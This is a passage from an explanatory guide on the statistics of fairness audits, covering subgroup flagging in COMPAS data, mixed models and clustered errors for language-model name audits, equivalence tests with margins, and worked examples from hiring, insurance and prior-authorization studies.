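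Cherian and Candès applied both methods to 6,781 defendants with COMPAS risk scores, using 58 groups formed from race, sex and age. They flagged a group if its false positive rate was demonstrably more than 5 points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Among African-American defendants, the flagged groups were the younger ones, and nearly every group under 25 was flagged. This suggests that age mattered as well as race, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

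They also looked for groups in which an unusually small share of the people rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The three flagged groups were women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the findings are not independent, and a chance shortfall in reoffending among the young white women rated high-risk could have contributed to all three. A 10% limit on false discoveries applies to the average over many audits, and when groups overlap this much, the flags in a single audit may be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

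*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster alternative that does not resample. In its simulations with 8,000 observations, the nominal 95% regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for a bootstrap based on Cherian and Candès's simplest algorithm. That algorithm produces one-sided bounds, and using its 95% cut-off in both directions would give coverage of roughly 90%, so the comparison may make the bootstrap look worse than it is. The paper's proof for flagging covers only groups that do not overlap.

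Tang and colleagues also use "certify" differently from Cherian and Candès. Their procedure certifies a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity, much like Himmelreich and colleagues' "optimist". The chi-square test on the people in the invented data gives a p-value of 0.60, so this rule would certify the model even though the gap between A and B could be as large as 11 points. Cherian and Candès's bounds are closer to the "pessimist", because they certify a group only if the data demonstrate adequate performance.

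## Repeating over prompts, names and sampled answers

Auditors of language models often have no test set of real people, so they send the model one profile, such as a résumé or a list of symptoms, under different names. If the same résumé gets a higher rating under white-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones, the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference. Economists developed the method by sending matched fictitious applications to employers. With a language model, an auditor can collect a hundred thousand answers cheaply, but those answers may cover only five names per group.

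### Names, templates and repeated calls

Suppose an audit compares two groups, using five names for each. It puts every name on 12 résumés and sends each résumé once with each of ten templates, which are different wordings of the request. The model returns a rating from 1 to 5. One call per combination makes 1,200 calls.

| Part of the design | Relation to the groups | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
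| Names | nested: each name belongs to one group | a name that attracts high ratings for some other reason, such as sounding upper-class, raises its group's average |
| Templates | crossed: every template goes with both groups | a template that lowers all ratings cancels out, but one that lowers them more for one group does not |
| Résumés | crossed | same as for templates |
| Repeated calls | inside each combination | random differences between answers average out |

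A mixed model is a regression that puts all of these into one equation. It has fixed effects, which it estimates individually, and random effects, which treat the names, templates or résumés as samples from larger populations. For this audit it would be:

rating = overall average + group + name + template + résumé + (template × group) + (résumé × group) + call noise

The group term is the gap, and it is the only fixed effect besides the overall average. The name term is how far a name's average rating is from its group's average. The template and résumé terms (random intercepts) shift both groups' ratings equally. The two interactions (random slopes) let the gap vary across templates and résumés. In the notation of the R package lme4, the model is `rating ~ group + (1 | name) + (1 + group | template) + (1 + group | resume)`.

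Published studies usually include only some of these terms. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) compares bias scores across six languages with prompt identity as a random effect, because the same prompts recur in every language and ordinary ANOVA would treat their scores as independent. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) uses the question and the seed as random effects. *PowerBench* (2026) treats its 24 language models as a sample and adds a random slope, so the effect of the variable under test can differ between models.

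### Which variance repeated calls cannot reduce

In a balanced design, the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of four parts:

- 2 × variance between names / names per group
- variance of the gap between templates / number of templates
- variance of the gap between résumés / number of résumés
- 2 × variance between calls / calls per group

Only the last part depends on the number of repeated calls. If names within a group have a standard deviation of 0.10 rating points, the first part is 2 × 0.01/5, or 0.004. The standard error therefore can't fall below √0.004, or about 0.063, however many calls the auditor makes.

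To compare ways of spending a budget, suppose also that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.08 between templates and 0.06 between résumés, and that single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Design | Total calls | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 names per group, 10 templates, 1 call each | 1,200 | 0.076 |
| The same with 10 calls each | 12,000 | 0.071 |
| The same with 100 calls each | 120,000 | 0.070 |
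| 5 names per group, 100 templates, 1 call each | 12,000 | 0.067 |
| 50 names per group, 10 templates, 1 call each | 12,000 | 0.038 |

Spending ten times as many calls on repetition hardly helps, while spending them on new names halves the standard error.

Ten names in two groups also leave only eight degrees of freedom, so a gap has to exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant. Even with unlimited calls, templates and résumés, it would have to exceed 0.15 rating points. A simple analysis that accounts for this is to average all the calls for each name and compare the five averages in one group with the five in the other, using Welch's t-test. This treats the templates and résumés as fixed.

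The design effect measures this problem as a loss of sample size. Its formula is the one Anglin uses for several texts from one person, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is now the number of answers per name or template and r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose an auditor estimates one group's average rating from ten templates, with 100 calls each and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. With 1,000 calls per template, the 10,000 answers would be equivalent to about 99. More calls to the same ten templates could never raise this number above 10/0.1, or 100. Treating the original 1,000 answers as independent would be pseudoreplication and would make the standard error 3.3 times too small.

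### Sampled answers and temperature

Some repetition is still useful. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a test in which the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller calculates the standard error from the questions' averages, not from the pooled answers.

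Auditors often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise. In the same example, a single sampled answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it lies between questions, where repeated calls can't reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% with sampling and 75% at temperature zero. When the answer is a single word or letter, the auditor can avoid the problem by recording the probability the model assigns to it.

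### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors account for related answers without a full mixed model. Miller's version takes four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from every score.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster, such as all the questions about one passage.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of scores.

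If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one because their deviations tend to cancel. Each cluster counts as a single observation if its scores are identical. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages.

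For an audit, the analyst can cluster by name, calculate a standard error for each group and add the squares to get the variance of the gap. This works well with hundreds of clusters but poorly with five. With five equally used names per group, the formula gives a standard error about 11% too small, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too low for eight degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval is only about three-quarters as wide as it should be.

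Clustering by name also ignores the templates, each of which is used with multiple names. A mixed model can account for both names and templates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue for generalized linear mixed models, which extend mixed models to yes-or-no answers. These models also estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variance comes from each source.

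### Templates that affect the groups differently

Using every template with both groups removes a great deal of noise. In this invented example, the average ratings differ much more between templates than between groups:

| Template | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 3.12 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 4.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 3.61 | 0.09 |
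| Mean | 3.66 | 3.59 | 0.07 |

If each group had its own five templates, with the same spread of ratings, the gap would have a standard error of 0.25. With shared templates the standard error is 0.028, because each template's general harshness cancels out. Only the template-by-group interaction remains, which is the variation in the last column. With this standard error, the gap has a t-statistic of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.06.

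This test doesn't account for the choice of names. All five templates use the same names, so a name that happens to get low ratings shifts all five gaps together, just as an unusual test set shifts the gap in every training run. The p-value of 0.06 therefore applies only to new templates with these names.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found large interactions of this kind when models chose a name to complete a sentence. Preferences were weak for sentences about friends playing with toys and stronger for a sentence about the next director of ten teams. The order of the names affected the choice more than gender, age, popularity or race did. An auditor can cancel an order effect by putting each group in each position equally often.

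### Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five models

In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, language models had favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

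Each domain had 12 profiles and 40 names, with five names for each combination of gender and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked sets of four with ties allowed. In the rating and decision tasks, every profile appeared under every name. In the ranking task, the models always ranked the four profiles as tied when they were identical or differed only in a hobby. The ranking results therefore come from sets with profiles of different quality, arranged so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

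The mixed model had random intercepts for the language model, profile, name and ranking set. The 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The predicted reversal for Black applicants in hiring didn't appear either, but the 95% interval, from −0.15 to +0.17 standard deviations, was wide enough to include a reversal of the size found in the aid benchmark.

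| Black minus white applicants | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating points | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending, rating points | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating points | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, ranking positions | +0.03 | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Hiring, ranking positions, with 12,000 extra placements | +0.008 | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The first two intervals exclude zero. The lending gap's uncorrected p-value would be about 0.002, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to pass the correction by itself. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their results fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings.

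**Equivalence bounds.** They also ran equivalence tests, whose null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin. The margins were the disparities from the aid benchmark, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. In hiring, the upper bounds were 0.084 points for any rating advantage and 0.052 positions for any ranking penalty. This rules out gaps as large as those in the aid benchmark, though only narrowly for ratings, and doesn't show that the remaining gap is negligible. For rankings in lending and triage, the smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

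**Planted disparities.** Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check that their method could find a real gap. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero. The check shows that the method can detect large gaps, but the dispute is about small ones.

Applicants listed first gained 0.11 ranking positions (95% interval, 0.03 to 0.18). This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that position matters more than demographics.

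Their test of alternative wordings shows how a misleading gap can appear when names and profiles are not fully crossed. With one rewording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. The schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. When the comparison used the same applications for both groups, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

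Names had little effect in this audit. Their random effect had a standard deviation of 0.004, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, and leaving out any one name changed no main estimate by more than 0.02. With ten names per race, variation that small would add about 0.002 to the standard error of a gap. But when Vohra and Ravikiran analyzed the extra hiring rankings, the mixed model attributed much of the variance to names. Because each name belongs to one race, the model could not separate name effects from race effects well, and the interval was five times as wide as in the original, smaller sample. They then dropped the random effect for names and clustered standard errors by ranking set. The bound of 0.052 positions therefore applies to these 40 names and not necessarily to others.

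The paper lists further limits. Names were the only sign of race and gender, and the design can't separate race from the social class that a name suggests. Twelve profiles per domain and five models are small samples. The prompts were minimal, and reasoning was switched off where possible. The equivalence bounds don't include variation between repeated calls. Allowing ties may also matter, because part of the original reversal could have come from forcing models to rank near-identical requests.

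### Two hiring audits that found gaps

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that five models rated women higher than men with identical Japanese résumés. They used 60 résumés, two jobs for each, and 12 male and 12 female names matched in pairs by popularity, for a total of 43,200 calls across three conditions. When the name was visible and the models had no special instructions, women scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale.

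| Analysis | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on 2,976 matched pairs of ratings | 0.162 | 0.135 to 0.189 |
| Mixed model | 0.162 | 0.121 to 0.203 |

Hoffstedde and colleagues treat the t-tests as descriptive because the same résumés and models recur in many pairs. Their main analysis is a mixed model with crossed random intercepts for résumé, model and name pair. Its interval is 1.5 times as wide as the one from the t-tests.

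Even this interval may be too narrow for a claim about Japanese names in general. The male and female names in a pair share an intercept, which cancels out of the gap. To cover new names, the model would need a random slope that lets the gap vary from pair to pair, but the paper describes only intercepts. With such a slope, the average gap would probably still be distinguishable from zero. Considering only variation between pairs, the gap's standard deviation across pairs would have to exceed 0.25 points for the average over 12 pairs to be indistinguishable from zero.

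The standardized gap ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3.3, which was not significant, to 0.38 for GPT-4o. A t-test on the five models' values gives a p-value of about 0.013, so the result doesn't depend on counting thousands of answers. Fitting the mixed model produced a warning that at least one random-effect variance was estimated at or near zero. With only five models or 12 name pairs, a mixed model can easily miss a real source of variation and leave it out of the standard error.

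In another condition, a filter replaced every name with a placeholder, and almost all of the women's advantage disappeared. The male and female prompts were then identical and the temperature was zero, yet 17% of the pairs still received different ratings. The standard deviation of those differences was 0.57 points, compared with about 0.74 when the names were visible. Much of the variation in individual comparisons was therefore noise between calls, which the study could not measure directly because it ran each combination only once.

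Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

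This design avoids the problem of having few names, because each group had between 670 and 1,452 different full names and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés. If names varied by 0.10 rating points, as in the invented audit, they would add no more than about 0.005 to the standard error, instead of 0.063. Keita and colleagues averaged over the ethnic groups, then ran paired t-tests with the résumé as the unit.

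The male and female versions also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models crossed these words with the name, title and pronouns. The male name, title and pronouns alone significantly raised the salary for three models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role, while the male-coded words raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Because the words came from small pools (ten adjectives, four leadership phrases and three sentences per gender), the effect of wording is estimated from far fewer distinct items than the effect of names.

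Earlier audits also found gaps in different directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one in which Black women received the worst advice across 42 templates, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations from 750,000 prompts favored white women's names. These studies used different models, tasks, names and prompts, so none of the disagreements can be traced to just one of those choices.

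### Changing the cue, the wording or the judge

**The demographic cue.** A name is only one way to tell a model about a user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". The study used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The same happened with gender gaps in eight of the nine combinations.

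Different lists of names produced almost the same pattern of responses, with an average correlation of 0.99, but responses to dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with responses to the other cues. Adding names would therefore make a name audit more precise, but it wouldn't show what happens when users reveal their group in another way. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of the users described as Black but at most 36% of those with Black-associated names. A small gap in a name audit may therefore partly reflect how weakly names signal race. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, so its effect may not be a response to race at all. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately.

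**Prompt wording.** Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models 2,016 questions about gender stereotypes in nine formats. The formats differed only in their instructions and in whether the answer options used upper-case or lower-case letters. One bias score was the difference in accuracy between questions whose right answer fits a stereotype and those whose right answer contradicts it. Each model's highest and lowest scores across the formats were 13 to 34 points apart. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this range for most models, to between 6 and 21 points. The ranking of the models also changed with the format.

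Those models, such as Llama 2, are now old, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces, or by paraphrasing. The changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. Each version ran once, so this share includes any noise from sampling the answers. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. These figures concern overall accuracy, and a typo that lowers two groups' scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. In Vohra and Ravikiran's corrected comparison, two rewordings had no detectable effect on the gap. An auditor therefore has to measure directly how much the gap changes with the wording (the template-by-group interaction).

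**The model used as a judge.** When answers are long, auditors often have another language model grade them. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used three judge models to label whether answers to mental-health questions recommended home care, a clinic visit or further tests. The judges agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For one set of answers, one judge's labels showed significantly more recommendations to visit a clinic when questions had few details than when they were detailed, while another judge's labels showed significantly fewer.

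That contradiction concerned writing style. The same labels showed no significant differences by race or gender, so the study does not show a judge reversing a demographic gap. The judges were also small models, and larger ones may agree more. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

A judge that is strict with everyone cancels out of a gap, as a harsh template does, provided that it grades both groups. A judge that is stricter with one group does not, and more answers will not reveal the problem. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write down the variance that judges add to a model's average score when an evaluator picks K judges at random from a panel of N:

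judge variance / K × (N − K)/(N − 1)

This formula includes neither the number of questions nor the number of answers. Zhu and colleagues cover all the judges without extra grading by rotating them, so that each grades an equal share of the answers. To measure a gap between two groups, each judge should grade an equal share of the answers from each group.

### When a fixed set of prompts is enough

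The formula gives zero when K equals N, because an evaluator who uses the whole panel has not sampled from it. The same reasoning applies to templates. If a hospital's software sends patients' questions to a language model in one of three fixed wordings, an audit that uses all three has no uncertainty from the choice of template. Adding 50 other wordings would measure performance on prompts that the hospital's software never sends.

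NIST, the US standards institute that published the report by Keller and colleagues, makes much the same distinction as Knopov and Shvai. It separates benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions from generalized accuracy over the wider population those questions represent. Evaluators often don't say which they mean. Fixed prompts are legitimate when the deployed system uses exactly those prompts, or when the claim is limited to a named benchmark, such as when comparing successive versions of a model. They are not enough to support a claim about how a model treats groups in general.

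Treating names as fixed is harder to justify, because future applicants will have other names. In the invented audit with 12,000 calls and five names per group, treating the templates as fixed lowers the standard error of the gap only from 0.071 to 0.066. Treating the names as fixed too lowers it to 0.020. A gap of 0.05 rating points would then be 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 0.8, but the result would apply only to those ten names.

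## Judging whether a significant gap is large enough to matter

Because the standard error shrinks as a sample grows, t rises even when the gap stays the same. For independent runs,

t = (average gap / standard deviation of the gap) × √(number of runs)

As a team adds runs, the fraction settles near a fixed value while the square root keeps growing, so t will eventually pass any cut-off unless the true gap is exactly zero. A gap of exactly zero is implausible, because two different sets of people would need to have identical average accuracy over all possible seeds. Suppose the true gap between A and B on the invented test set were 0.1 points, or a tenth of one person in group B, with the same standard deviation of 1.34 points. The team would need about 1,400 runs to detect it with 80% power.

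Larger samples of people have the same effect. With 1.4 million people in each group, an audit would have 80% power to distinguish an accuracy of 90.0% from one of 89.9%. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that a significance test on a large administrative data set will flag gaps well within what a regulator tolerates.

### Standardized effect sizes

Researchers often report an effect size beside the p-value to show how large a difference is. One such measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a later extension added 2.0 as "huge". In the invented data, the gap between groups A and B is 3.0 percentage points and its standard deviation over seeds is 1.34, so d is about 2.2. This counts as a huge effect, even though the models make only three more mistakes per 100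 people in group B than in group A.

The label is misleading because the divisor is the spread over seeds. This version of d measures how consistently the gap recurs when the team retrains the model, so a tiny gap that hardly varies also gets a high value. Cohen's h is calculated from the two rates themselves:

h = 2 arcsin √0.90 − 2 arcsin √0.87 = 2.498 − 2.404 = 0.094

The arcsine transformation makes a given h about equally easy to detect anywhere between 0% and 100%. Dividing the gap by the spread of individual results, about 32 points, gives nearly the same value as h.

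| What the gap is compared with | Effect size | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over single seeds, 1.34 points | 2.2 | huge |
| Spread over averages of four seeds, 0.67 points | 4.5 | huge |
| Spread of individual results, 32 points | 0.09 | less than small |
| The two rates, using Cohen's h | 0.09 | less than small |

Cohen's h can also make a serious gap look small. If a model misses 1% of cancers in one group and 3% in another, h is only 0.15, although the model misses cancers three times as often in the second group. The conventional labels for h don't reflect how harmful a mistake is. Readers can judge a gap more easily from the two error rates and the number of extra mistakes per 100 or 1,000 people. For groups A and B, the error rates are 10% and 13%, so group B gets three more mistakes per 100 people, or 30% more.

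### Testing whether a gap is negligible

In an equivalence test, the analyst has to set a margin, the largest gap they regard as negligible, before seeing the data. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the gap is negligible.

The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One tests whether the gap is above the lower limit, and the other whether it is below the upper limit:

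t for the lower limit = (gap + margin) / standard error

t for the upper limit = (gap − margin) / standard error

With a gap of 3 points, a standard error over seeds of 0.6, and a margin of 5 points, the two test statistics are (3 + 5)/0.6 = 13.3 and (3 − 5)/0.6 = −3.3. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, here 0.015. Because both tests have to succeed, they need no correction for multiple testing.

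A confidence interval gives the same decision. The gap passes at the 0.05 level if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

| Gap between A and B, 5-point margin | Over seeds | Over people |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for a gap of zero | 0.0075 | 0.39 |
| 90% interval, points | 1.7 to 4.3 | −2.7 to +8.7 |
| p-value for equivalence | 0.015 | 0.28 |

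Across seeds, the gap for this method on this test set is both significant and negligible, because it is above zero but below 5 points. Across people, the interval includes both zero and gaps well above 5 points, so it doesn't show whether there is a gap or whether any gap is negligible.

Showing that a gap is negligible can take more data than detecting it. If the true accuracies are 90% and 87%, detecting the gap takes about 1,770 people per group, but showing that it is smaller than 5 points takes about 3,140, because the true gap is only 2 points below that 5-point margin. The test needs a standard error of about 0.8 points for 80% power, but the 1,000 people in group A alone contribute 0.95 points, so recruiting more people only from group B would not be enough.

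### Four possible verdicts

A significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, and the invented data can produce all of them.

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval not inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | There is a gap, and it is negligible (A − B over seeds, 5-point margin) | There is a gap, and it may be large enough to matter (A − B over seeds, 4-point margin) |
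| **Not significant** | There may be no gap, and any gap is negligible (A − C over seeds, 5-point margin) | Inconclusive (A − B over people, 5-point margin) |

A large p-value cannot show that two groups are equal. Two of these outcomes have a non-significant gap, but only one supports a claim that the groups are treated alike. The gap between A and C over seeds has a p-value of 0.11, and its 90% interval, from −0.1 to 4.1 points, lies within a 5-point margin. The gap between A and B over people has a larger p-value, 0.39, but could be almost 9 points.

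When a gap is significant but has not been shown to be negligible, the next step is to test whether it exceeds the margin. The gap between A and B over seeds exceeds a 1-point margin because its whole 90% interval lies above 1 point. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops a similar test, which calculates a lower bound for each group's disparity and declares a violation if the bound is above the tolerated limit. When the true disparity is exactly at the limit, the test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time in large samples, and less often when the disparity is smaller.

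Tang and colleagues recommend this strict test for formal findings, where a false accusation does serious harm. For early warnings, where missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm, they propose more sensitive tests that produce more false alarms near the limit. An auditor must therefore decide which mistake is worse before choosing a test.

### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

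Machine-learning papers often say that a new method performs "on par" with an old one after two or three runs of each. Knopov and Shvai calculated how likely such a comparison is to demonstrate equivalence. Their example compared two ways of training an image model to recognize unfamiliar kinds of images, with two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01 in AUC. The observed difference was 0.0056, and its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, nearly four times as wide as the range the margin allowed.

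In simulations with the same variance, two runs per method demonstrated equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. The experiment was almost certain to be inconclusive before it began. For identical methods and 80% power, the required number is approximately

runs per method = 2 × variance between runs × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of missing the margin on each side, for a total of 20%. After allowing for the uncertainty in an estimated variance, the formula gives:

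| Margin, AUC | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.015 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 |

The last number is a minimum, because Knopov and Shvai do not trust the formula for fewer than five runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply if the methods really differ. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, twelve runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. All these numbers are rough, because the variance was estimated from two runs per method. The estimate of twelve could plausibly be as low as four or as high as thousands.

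Here too, a short pilot can lead a team to plan too few runs. Knopov and Shvai tried pilots of five runs per method on a collection of 1,000 small networks that differed only in their seeds. Main experiments planned from the pilot's variance demonstrated equivalence 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Using the upper limit of an 80% confidence bound for the variance raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

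These results concern differences between training methods, but the calculation also works for gaps between groups. Each run gives one gap, so the calculation uses the variance of the gap and drops the factor of 2. The invented team would need about 17 runs to show that the gap on this test set is smaller than 1 point if the true gap is zero, and about 46 if it is half a point.

With enough runs, a tiny change in the margin can determine whether a difference counts as negligible. Knopov and Shvai used 25 pairs of BERT models to compare two learning rates, which control how fast a model changes during training. On MNLI, a test of logical inference, accuracy differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. That difference is significant but also negligible with a 1-point margin. On the sentiment test SST-2, the interval was 0.67 to 1.01 points, so the difference could not be called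 negligible because the upper end exceeded the same margin by 0.01 points.

Rare failures can mislead an equivalence test, just as they can mislead a t-test. If a method has no gap in 90% of runs but a 60-point gap in the rest, the average gap is 6 points, which exceeds a 5-point margin. Yet if five runs happen to include no failures, the gap would appear negligible.

### Car insurance premiums in Illinois

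Huang and Hooker used equivalence tests to examine prices from 34 car insurers. Their data were quotes for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, in 923 zip codes. They compared zip codes where most residents were not white with the others, after adjusting for the average cost of claims and whether the zip code was in Chicago.

An insurer had to meet two margins based on existing guidance. The ratio of the two prices had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and the difference had to be less than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. All 34 insurers failed. Prices in the mostly non-white zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher.

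The result for the insurers with the smallest gaps depended on the choice of margin. Garrison's premiums were about 9% higher in mostly non-white zip codes, with a 90% interval of roughly 8% to 11%. The whole interval lies inside the ratio margin but outside the 5% margin. USAA Casualty had almost the same result. Ordinary significance tests also flagged all 34 companies, so the equivalence tests found no disparity that the usual method would have missed. They would have changed the conclusion for an insurer with a significant gap below 5%.

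Huang and Hooker also tested whether the measure of risk partly stood in for race. They checked how much its coefficient changed when they added the racial makeup of the zip code to the regression. Under the usual formula, which treats the two regressions as independent, none of the changes was significant. But both regressions use the same prices, and a formula that accounts for this gave standard errors 92% smaller on average. With that correction, the change was significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 of them it was larger than 10%, the minimum they had chosen.

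Under the 10% rule, a statistically significant gap is not enough to flag an insurer, but the rule compares only the estimate with the threshold, without accounting for uncertainty. Geico Indemnity was flagged with a change of 10.2%, while Metropolitan Group was not, with 9.3%. Judging from the published standard errors, the 90% intervals for both companies include 10%, so a test against the threshold would have been inconclusive for both.

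Huang and Hooker present the study as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer. The data describe neighborhoods, not individual customers, and the regressions omit factors that insurers may legitimately use. Their broader argument is that an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which controls the pricing system and can collect more data. As under the standard of Himmelreich and colleagues' "pessimist", the insurer has to show that any disparity is within the margin, and a wide interval leads to a finding of "insufficient information".

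### A company's test of its own product

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) evaluates software that either recommends approval or refers the case to a person. All three authors work for Anterior, which makes the software, so they chose the metric and margin for their own product.

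The study compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted any disagreement as an error. It did not compare approval rates, because medical guidelines can justify different rates for different groups. It set a margin of 5 percentage points and required the 95% interval to lie within it.

| Groups compared | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, points |
|---|---|---|
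| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 |
| Non-white and white patients | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 |

A 5-point margin is generous when the error rate is only about 6%. If one group had an error rate of 6% and another had 10.5%, the second rate would be nearly twice the first, yet the gap would count as negligible. The comparisons by sex and age would also pass with a 2-point margin, but the comparison by socioeconomic status would need about 3 points.

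Selvaraj and colleagues were more cautious about race, which the records gave for only 920 patients. The interval in the table lies inside the margin, but the intervals adjusted for the medical guideline and one other factor extended slightly beyond it, so they called the evidence inconclusive. The adjusted results would probably have passed with the usual 90% intervals, so the company's choice of method was unfavorable to its product here. Even a pass would have shown little about any particular minority, because the analysis combined all non-white patients into one group.

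### Fourteen models screening job applicants

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a callback.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favored Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. The number of models whose gap matters depends heavily on the margin. The table applies four possible margins to the published 95% intervals.

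| Margin, points | Gap within the margin | Undecided | Gap larger than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 models | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
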